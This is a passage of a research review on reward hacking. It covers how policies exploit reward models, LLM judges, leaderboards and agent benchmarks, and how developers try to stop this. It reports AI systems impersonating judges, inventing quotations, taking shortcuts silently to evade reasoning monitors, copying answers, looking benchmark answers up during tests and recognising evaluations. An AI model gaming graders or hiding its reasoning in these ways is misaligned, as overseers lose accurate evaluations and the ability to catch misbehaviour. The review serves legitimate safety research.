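In Cooper, new information came from an answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried to improve a reward model without new human labels or a key. They trained an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. Whenever a response passed the target's threshold, the attacker's reward was

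R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. The large λ directs the search towards responses that the second model considers terrible.

The attack worked on three of the best public reward models of the time. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third, with 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation. Human evaluators confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had succeeded, depending on the target.

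Bukharin and colleagues ran their retraining experiments on smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They paired about 1,000 adversarial responses with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. On real preference data, policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. In tests with a gold model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was again that the decline came later. The procedure took about three times as much computation as standard training.

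This is the clearest case of a retrained grader improving without outside information. In the tests with a gold model, the two reward models had learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of their training examples. The retraining added the assumption that a response is probably bad if one grader scores it high and the other scores it very low. In those tests, the retrained reward model also did at least as well as pools that averaged their members' scores and pools that subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

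Bukharin and colleagues suggest why the penalty might work less well. For ordinary responses, disagreement between the two graders had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05), so penalizing it mostly adds noise. The correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's responses, so extreme disagreement was useful for finding bad examples to train on.

The method can't find a response that fools both graders, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. It removes grader-specific exploits and leaves universal ones, as the universal-exploit hypothesis predicts. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the three large reward models, but this doesn't show that universal exploits are rare, because the search looked for responses that a second reward model would reject.

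In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. None of these retraining experiments tested that hypothesis, which would require comparing the exploits that survive retraining with those it removes, and counting how many outside graders each kind fools.

### An opponent that adapts to the policy

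Debate training changes what the judge reads without updating the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The policy wrote a solution and then, under a different prompt, argued as a critic that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times. If the solution won six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25. Training did not use the answer key.

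Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A policy rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

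The critic had no outside source of truth, but it could point out errors that the judge might miss. Its ability to adapt also seems to have mattered. In preliminary runs with frozen critics, results were no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. If that holds up, it suggests that a critic that adapts helps more than a fixed one. However, the frozen critics were separate models, so they may have differed from the trained critic in other ways.

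Another weakness of the main comparison is that the policy faced less optimization pressure at any given step in the debate runs. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate a quarter as high in those runs for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The lower pressure could explain some of the delay in gaming, but it is less likely to explain the higher peak.

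An adaptive critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by requiring critiques of 50 to 150 words. The critic still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, despite instructions to concede when a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as genuine. Letting the policy write a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable and almost restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge.

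## Training runs in which known exploits are penalized or blocked

A developer who notices an exploit can block it with a rule that rejects any answer containing it or takes points off. This is quicker than retraining the grader or adding a critic, but the policy keeps training and may find another exploit.

The replacement might be another exploit of the same kind, such as a different empty phrase that fools the same judge. It might be a broader exploit that also fools judges that rejected the old one. Or it might be a less visible exploit that earns the same undeserved reward but leaves fewer signs. Only a shift towards broader exploits would support the universal-exploit hypothesis. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to test the policy's exploits from before and after the block on outside graders, and we know of no experiment that did this. Existing experiments do show how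 quickly a replacement appears and what kind it tends to be.

### Which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. A pattern's exposure is

N × p × a

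where N is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as a correct answer. If the policy produces a pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3. The pattern should then earn about three undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

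Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO. The only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They studied 14 types of answer that contain no maths but fool some judges, including stray symbols, opening phrases with nothing after them, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages. They tested a typical example of each type on 471 problems with each of seven judges. One small judge built for checking answers accepted almost none of them, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 85% of problems but almost none of the other types.

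Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses fitted any of the 14 types, too few for training to pick up. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once. How often the policy produced a pattern therefore didn't depend on how well that pattern fooled the judge.

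Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, 33 of them with planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in only 2. Exposure also predicted how many steps passed before exploitation began, with each doubling of exposure roughly halving that number.

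Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in those runs, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8%. They chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure but the other had either higher acceptance or higher frequency. In all six runs, the pattern with higher exposure became the first exploit. In two of them, the judge accepted an unsupported explanation 90% of the time and a claim of authority only 61% of the time, but the policy produced the claim of authority three to six times as often and exploited it first.

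All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. An accepted exploit has more effect on training when most of the other answers in its GRPO group fail, and the same reward had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems as on easy ones. Zhou's policy likewise inflated its judge's scores much less once it could reason and solve most of the problems.

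The evidence is limited to one small policy and a list of known patterns that the researchers had planted. Other exploits occur without planting. For example, any policy that fails most of its problems often produces fluent but wrong solutions from the start of training, like those that fooled Zhou's judges.

### Blocking a pattern

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier ones with a rule that always rejected one of the patterns. The policy found an exploit in all four.

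Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, rather than the one the policy had exploited first. The block didn't change the outcome, and the policy again used the same exploit first. A developer could easily make this mistake by testing a judge on a list of known tricks and blocking the one it accepts most often.

The other two runs blocked the exploit that had come first in the original run. This delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In one of them, the replacement was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, Lyu and colleagues had predicted a fake system message, but a claim of authority came first. The judge accepted the fake message on 30% of problems, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's ordinary outputs. GRPO reinforces only above-average answers, so a pattern that does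 no better than ordinary ones won't spread, however often the policy writes it.

The replacement exploits were also empty answers that fooled the same judge. Nothing in these runs favoured a broader exploit, because the policy had to get past only one judge and one rule. The planted patterns also gave the policy ready alternatives. Without them, it might take much longer to find a replacement, so delays in ordinary training may not be as short.

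### Why a second exploit can take over

A later exploit can replace the first. In six runs, a second pattern emerged later, and in every case the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of these, all two-pattern runs, the second pattern had completely replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure had been much lower before training.

The group average explains this too. At the start, most answers are ordinary attempts, and the judges accepted about a fifth of these on hard problems. Many exploits beat that average, so the one that collects rewards fastest becomes the most common. Once an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time fills most groups, the average is near 60%, and another pattern can spread only if its acceptance rate is higher and the policy still produces it. In one run, the judge accepted the other planted pattern more often, but the policy had already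 stopped producing it, so the first exploit stayed.

### What exposure implies for rotation

Lyu and colleagues used one judge per run and didn't test rotation, so what follows is an inference from their formula. Suppose a developer has J judges and draws one at random for each response. The policy's habits at the start of training are the same whoever the judge is, so p doesn't change. As before, only the pool's average acceptance rate counts, so the exposure is

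N × p × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_J)/J

Patterns that many judges accept therefore move up the order, as illustrated by the acceptance rates Lyu and colleagues measured for two of their patterns.

| Judge | Lone symbol | Opening phrase with nothing after it |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85% | 3% |
| Average of the three | 72% | 50% |

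Suppose the policy produces each pattern in 2% of its responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the only judge, the opening phrase has an exposure of 4.4 and the symbol 3.5, so the policy should exploit the opening phrase first. With all three judges in rotation, the opening phrase's exposure falls to 2.6 and the symbol's rises slightly to 3.7. The policy should then exploit the symbol first, which works on all three judges, and this first exploit should appear about as early as it would have without rotation.

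How often the policy writes each pattern still matters. If it wrote the opening phrase one and a half times as often as the symbol, the opening phrase would come first even under rotation. A universal exploit that the policy almost never writes may not turn up during a run of ordinary length. Rotation can also cause a real delay if some of the judges are strict. Adding a fourth judge that accepts neither pattern would cut both exposures by a quarter, so exploitation should take about a third longer to begin.

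The group average should strengthen the effect of rotation as training continues. Suppose every judge accepts 22% of the policy's ordinary answers. If one judge in five accepts a pattern 90% of the time and the others never do, its average is 18%, so it can't spread. An exploit that each of the five accepts 40% of the time can spread. Once it fills most groups, only a pattern with a higher average can displace it, so a long run should drift towards whatever the pool accepts most often. If the developer drew one judge per group instead, GRPO's rescaling would change these numbers.

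A developer could estimate these exposures before training. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each pattern by sampling 4,000 responses, only about 5% of what one run generates. But such an estimate misses any pattern that isn't on the developer's list.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, build the list while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, starts with an ordinary reward model. Every five steps, a language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that training would reinforce, and it can add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every response against the whole list, and the policy's reward is

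r − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

where r is the reward model's score. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the responses in a batch trigger it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. GLM 5.2 graded quality on a separate benchmark for each task, scoring counselling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

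| Task | Reward | Highest benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When known exploits were penalized, quality rose for longer, peaked higher and fell less afterwards. The penalized policies also ended with somewhat lower scores from the reward model, so they had optimized those scores less. That could partly explain the smaller fall, but it doesn't easily explain the higher peak.

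Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with the same filler word rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost all stories took on a galactic theme, whatever the prompt. By the end, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize had listed for that task, and replies averaged more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates.

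The overall gain may be partly due to the choice of benchmark. Late in training, the largest improvement in counselling, 1.14 points, was on whether the replies sounded natural and avoided formulas, which is close to what the penalties targeted. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the results, which can favor the method, but two judges from other companies found gains at least as large. All the graders were language models, and each task had only one run of each kind.

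The policy kept acquiring habits that needed penalties, and Dynalize was still adding penalties at step 187 in counselling and step 180 in story writing. Many closely resembled earlier ones. Five of the 20 counselling penalties were for explaining symptoms or techniques when the patient hadn't asked, and these five were added between steps 25 and 177. Either the policy kept finding versions of the same exploit that the existing wording missed, or GLM 5.2 kept describing the same habit in new words.

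### Retraining on the penalized habits

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether their list could repair the reward model. From the responses generated in training, they built about 15,000 pairs, labelling a response that triggered no penalties as better than one that triggered at least one. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 original training examples. When a policy was trained against the new model, its benchmark score again rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing.

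When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it listed 15 habits, which they call "mostly different" from the original 20. Some clearly are different, such as replying with a single word or fragment, which is almost the reverse of the padding the old reward model favoured. But at least six of the 15 closely match earlier ones, including asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before asking a question, and offering a menu of answers. The policy found new weaknesses, but the retraining seems to have left some of the old ones in place.

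The method of building the pairs may be partly responsible. The preferred response in each pair had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data could have passed on any bias that the penalties had missed. Accuracy on ordinary preference data was nearly the same for the old reward model (78.5%) and the new one (78.6%), so it did not reveal the problem. Iterated retraining had been better at preventing collapse, but it used new judgments from a gold model in every round.

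Baldo and colleagues did not check whether the habits that survived the penalty would also fool other reward models. Some probably would, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained reward models all overrated certain habits of length and form. But that would be evidence of a shift towards universal exploits only if the surviving habits fooled more outside graders than the ones the penalty removed.

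### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, even if it still took one.

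Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

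If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%. A developer who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the decline probably came from the pressure on the reasoning and not from training in general. Google cites this incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

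Silent shortcuts, which a model takes without mentioning them in its reasoning, are a serious problem because that reasoning is useful for catching cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that on coding tasks, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and outputs. Without that evidence, developers will also find it harder to write the next rule or penalty.

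Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully solve this. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT means chain of thought, the written reasoning) points out that a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that escape a penalty, training will reinforce that reasoning too. Baldo and colleagues saw rewarded habits spread similarly, even without penalties. Their reward model scored only the finished stories, yet the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

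An exploit can become less visible without working on more graders. Google's figures don't show whether the silent shortcuts would have fooled other graders, so they don't support the universal-exploit hypothesis. But they do suggest a risk for pools. If all the graders in a pool detect shortcuts mainly by looking for mentions of them in the reasoning, a model that stops mentioning them will get past every grader.

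## The record of public benchmarks and leaderboards

Hundreds of developers search for high scores on a public leaderboard, much as a single algorithm does in a training run. They submit models, read the scores, keep whatever did well and try again, so together they optimize for the score even if none of them means to cheat. The public record covers test sets that never changed, benchmarks that get new questions every month, and a leaderboard where the questions and the graders change with every vote.

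### How reuse spoils a test set

A test set gives an honest estimate of a model's accuracy as long as nobody used that test set to design the model. If a developer fixes k classifiers in advance and scores them on n questions, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 questions, all the scores are within 2.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. For a million classifiers, the margin grows only to 3.0 points.

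The formula fails once each new classifier depends on earlier scores, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and a developer who can't answer any of them submits 1,000 random answer sheets. Most score slightly above or below 50%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. The resulting sheet scores about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

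At first, this kind of gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the same growth rate for the worst-case error of the leaderboards on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and ranks the final entries on a separate part of the test set that gave no feedback during the contest.

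Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points, a random answer sheet in the example would need to score about 52% to change the published score. The chance that any of the 1,000 would do so is only about 3%, so the developer would learn almost nothing.

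The proof bounds how much the leaderboard can reveal. Scores run from 0 to 1, so if each improvement must exceed a margin of η, there can be only about 1/η improvements, and a short message could record all the feedback. For k submissions and n questions, the error then grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, so extra submissions add very little to it. The bound is loose, at more than 15 points for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions. But in a simulated attack, the Ladder's scores showed only a small bias, while Kaggle's method rapidly became less accurate as submissions increased.

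Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, lets the developer examine the training data freely but query the test set only through an algorithm. If a result on the training data also holds on the test set, the algorithm confirms it, which reveals a single bit. If the two differ, the algorithm returns the test-set value with random noise added, so that no answer depends much on any single test question. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided the developer doesn't overfit too many times.

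Thresholdout and the Ladder stop developers from learning particular questions, but they can't detect an exploit that works on any question. If a trick raises the score equally on the training data and the test set, Thresholdout confirms the result and the Ladder publishes it as an improvement. Both methods also rely on each participant having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If someone used 27 accounts, the organizer would need a test set 27 times as large or would have to accept a worst-case error three times as high.

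### What the replications found

The theory describes what someone determined to cheat could do. Several studies measured what developers did, but the models they covered are now obsolete.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been reusing the old test sets for most of a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a model that was one point better on the old test was more than one point better on the new one. This pattern is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop, because overfitting to the old test sets should have made the later gains shrink on new images.

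Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in how the replication selected its images. Correcting for this noise reduced the drop from 11.7 percentage points to 3.6.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle contests and likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier found little evidence of it in the one real contest they examined.

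One reason may be that the submissions were so similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues showed that ImageNet models get the same images right far more often than their accuracies alone would predict. A thousand similar models therefore reveal only as much about the test set as a much smaller number of independent ones. Such correlation makes it safer to reuse a test set, even though it weakens a pool of graders.

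Language models brought a new problem, because the web text they train on may include the test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems matched in style and difficulty to the popular GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and models that could more easily reproduce GSM8k's text tended to drop more. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting, and every model could solve many of the new problems.

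So the older record contains less gaming than the theory allows. But it can't rule out exploits of the scoring rule, because each replication changed the questions and kept the scoring rule the same.

### Benchmarks refreshed by date

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both released in 2024, make it routine to retest models on new questions. LiveBench adds questions based on recent sources such as news articles and maths competitions, and scores answers against an answer key, without a language-model judge. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records when each was published, so a developer can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training data ends.

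New problems may also be harder, so the comparison needs a second model. In an invented example, model A's accuracy falls from 60% on last year's problems to 40% on this year's, while model B, whose training data covers both years, goes from 62% to 58%. If the two models are otherwise similar, harder problems explain about 4 points of A's drop, and the other 16 probably come from memorization.

When LiveCodeBench came out, some DeepSeek models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after roughly the date the models were released, which suggests that they had seen the earlier problems. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on maths contests as soon as the problems are public, found strong signs that many models had seen the 2024 questions of AIME, an American contest. But the best models also did well on new contests, so memorization had inflated their scores but did not account for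 most of their ability.

In software engineering, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a larger gap. The same agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixed 43% of the bugs in the established benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 19% in a newly collected set. The older benchmark contains only bugs that people checked for clarity and solvability, and the new one draws on many more projects, so memorization may explain only part of the difference. We know of no comparison that isolates the effect of memorization in the frontier models of late 2026.

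A model with internet access can also find answers it never memorized. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, described how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers during the test. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%. New questions prevent this only until someone posts their answers online.

### Evaluators who know less than developers

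Refreshed questions usually resemble the old ones. A developer can't memorize next month's coding problems, but can predict that they will be coding problems and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game in which the evaluator knows only some of the many tasks that matter to society. The developer may know others, perhaps from private tests of its own.

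If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training for that list, and no scoring formula can guarantee good results on the rest. Truong and colleagues' alternative is to keep the list secret and draw the test task at random. The developer then trains for every task it believes might appear, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. The social loss is at most

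4B × TV(μ, π)

where μ gives each task's importance to society, π is the developer's belief about what the test will cover, and B is the largest difference in score that any task can produce. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A developer whose beliefs match society's needs therefore has no reason to specialize.

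But each round of testing reveals something. If the evaluator uses k of N tasks per round, the bound on the loss after t rounds is kt/(kt + N) of its maximum. With 400 tasks and 8 per round, the bound is 17% of the maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 50. Using one task per round would lower the 50-round figure to 11%, but the scores would be nearly three times as noisy.

Drawing more tasks from the same source doesn't solve this, because the developer is learning what the source contains. The evaluator also has to find out what the test is missing, for example from users' complaints, and add it. If each round shifts a tenth of the test towards such gaps, the long-run bound in the same example stays near 17%. In simulations built from 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator corrected the test in this way, in which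 case it peaked and then declined. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the test, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

This theory explains neglect but not exploits, because in its model a higher score on a task always represents real improvement on that task. It supports refreshing what a benchmark covers, but it can't show whether refreshing removes tricks that exploit the scoring.

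### LMArena

LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has the most thorough rotation of evaluators in the public record. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Because visitors supply both the prompts and the votes, a model can't memorize a fixed set of questions or learn the quirks of a single judge. If changing the evaluator were enough to prevent gaming, LMArena should be very hard to game.

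Yet style has a measurable effect on the votes. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of the LMArena team added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for differences between the two answers in length and in the use of headings, bold text and lists:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here r is a model's rating with style held constant, each z is a standardized difference in one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. Length had by far the largest coefficient, about 0.25, so if two models were otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time. The correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini down the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up.

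The correction is estimated from votes, not from an experiment. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and then the correction takes away credit the model deserved. It also covers only the features that someone thought to count, which don't include flattery, humour or a confident tone.

The correction can miss some cases, as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed in April 2025. An experimental version of the model reached second place on LMArena with long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version Meta released publicly ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model had been customized for human preference.

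### Private testing

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which documents how some companies tested many unreleased variants on LMArena and made public only the ones they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, training on arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from arena prompts.

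LMArena disputed the analysis. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, that any developer could do such testing, and that it published a score only for the model a company released. It also argued that testing variants helps developers learn which one people prefer, and that new votes continue to correct a model's score after release.

That last argument is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. Chance alone gives each rating a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest of the 27 will be about 13 points too high on average. If LMArena keeps those votes and collects 27,000 more for that variant, the new votes dilute the effect of luck, and the excess falls to little more than 1 point.

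A real difference in appeal persists when the voters change. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points because some are chattier or better formatted, the company will end up with one that voters really do prefer, rated nearly 40 points above the average variant, and new voters will prefer it too. Private testing is then a search for whatever most people like, and because the voters keep changing, it finds shared tastes rather than the quirks of a few.

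### Are shared tastes a universal exploit?

A model that wins votes on LMArena by being friendly isn't gaming the leaderboard if the score is meant to measure which answers people enjoy reading. But if readers treat the ranking as a measure of accuracy or reasoning, an appealing style is an exploit that works on most voters.

Votes alone can't separate the two, but an experiment with an answer key nearly can. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with standard methods and had people judge the answers with a time limit of a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems. The exploit worked on many of the people, even though different people checked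 different answers.

So the judgment that human voters share can be open to a universal exploit, at least when they lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. Zhou found a similar pattern in language-model judges from different families, which all tended to accept a finished solution that looked right. LMArena's visitors can check answers but don't have to, and many prompts have no correct answer to check against.

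We can't tell whether changing the voters made this worse, because no one has run a second arena with the same models and a fixed panel of judges to compare with LMArena. Models also became longer-winded and better formatted for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard, including training against reward models that also scored these traits highly. The history of refreshed benchmarks is hard to interpret too, because maintainers tend to replace questions after they suspect a problem. A benchmark with frequent refreshes and a lot of gaming may have been refreshed because of the gaming. These records can show that an exploit still worked after the evaluator changed, but not that the change favoured it.

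### Flaws that recur in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks give a model a computer and a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program checks the result. This should make them harder to game than a vote, because running a test is normally a good external check. But the agent often works in the environment where the test runs, so the test's reliability depends on how well it is isolated from the agent.

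*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated system that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the work. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The flaws fall into eight classes. The table shows how many benchmarks had a major flaw in each class, meaning one that directly made the high scores possible. Some benchmarks had major flaws in two classes.

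| Class of flaw | Benchmarks with this major flaw |
|---|---|
| Agent and evaluator not properly separated | 4 |
| Evaluator trusts output that the agent can influence | 4 |
| Answers within the agent's reach | 2 |
| Evaluator runs material supplied by the agent | 2 |
| Weak text matching | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | 1 |
| Language-model judge open to manipulation | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | 0 |

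Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A maintainer who replaces the questions may happen to remove single-task flaws, but a weakness in the shared scoring system will affect every new question too.

The same classes of weakness recur across benchmarks from different teams, so an agent that has learned to look for answers within its reach could score higher on several benchmarks, even if the details differ. But BenchJack wrote a separate exploit for each benchmark, and nobody tested whether an agent trained on some of them would exploit the others. The results therefore show that the benchmarks share design weaknesses, but not that a model has learned a universal exploit.

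Models find such weaknesses without being told to look. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which saw the 2025 models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet game more than 30% of its evaluation runs. They also cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes already in the projects' histories.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost never worked, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked one of a judge's weaknesses, the policy began exploiting another.

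Repeating the loop worked better on those four benchmarks, which already had sound designs with strong isolation and predictable scoring. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on all of them and zero on two. On the others, the flaw was often part of the design itself, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process, and a small repair couldn't fix it. Even where BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, another auditor, or a model trained for months on the same benchmark, might still find one.

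### Recognizing a test

Even with new questions and better isolation, a model that can detect when it is being evaluated could behave well then and differently at other times. It would only need to recognize signs that many tests share, such as an artificial setting or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

Recognizing a benchmark can also make ordinary cheating easier. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which public benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. The questions ask for obscure facts, and answers to some of them had leaked onto the web, which is an older problem with public benchmarks.

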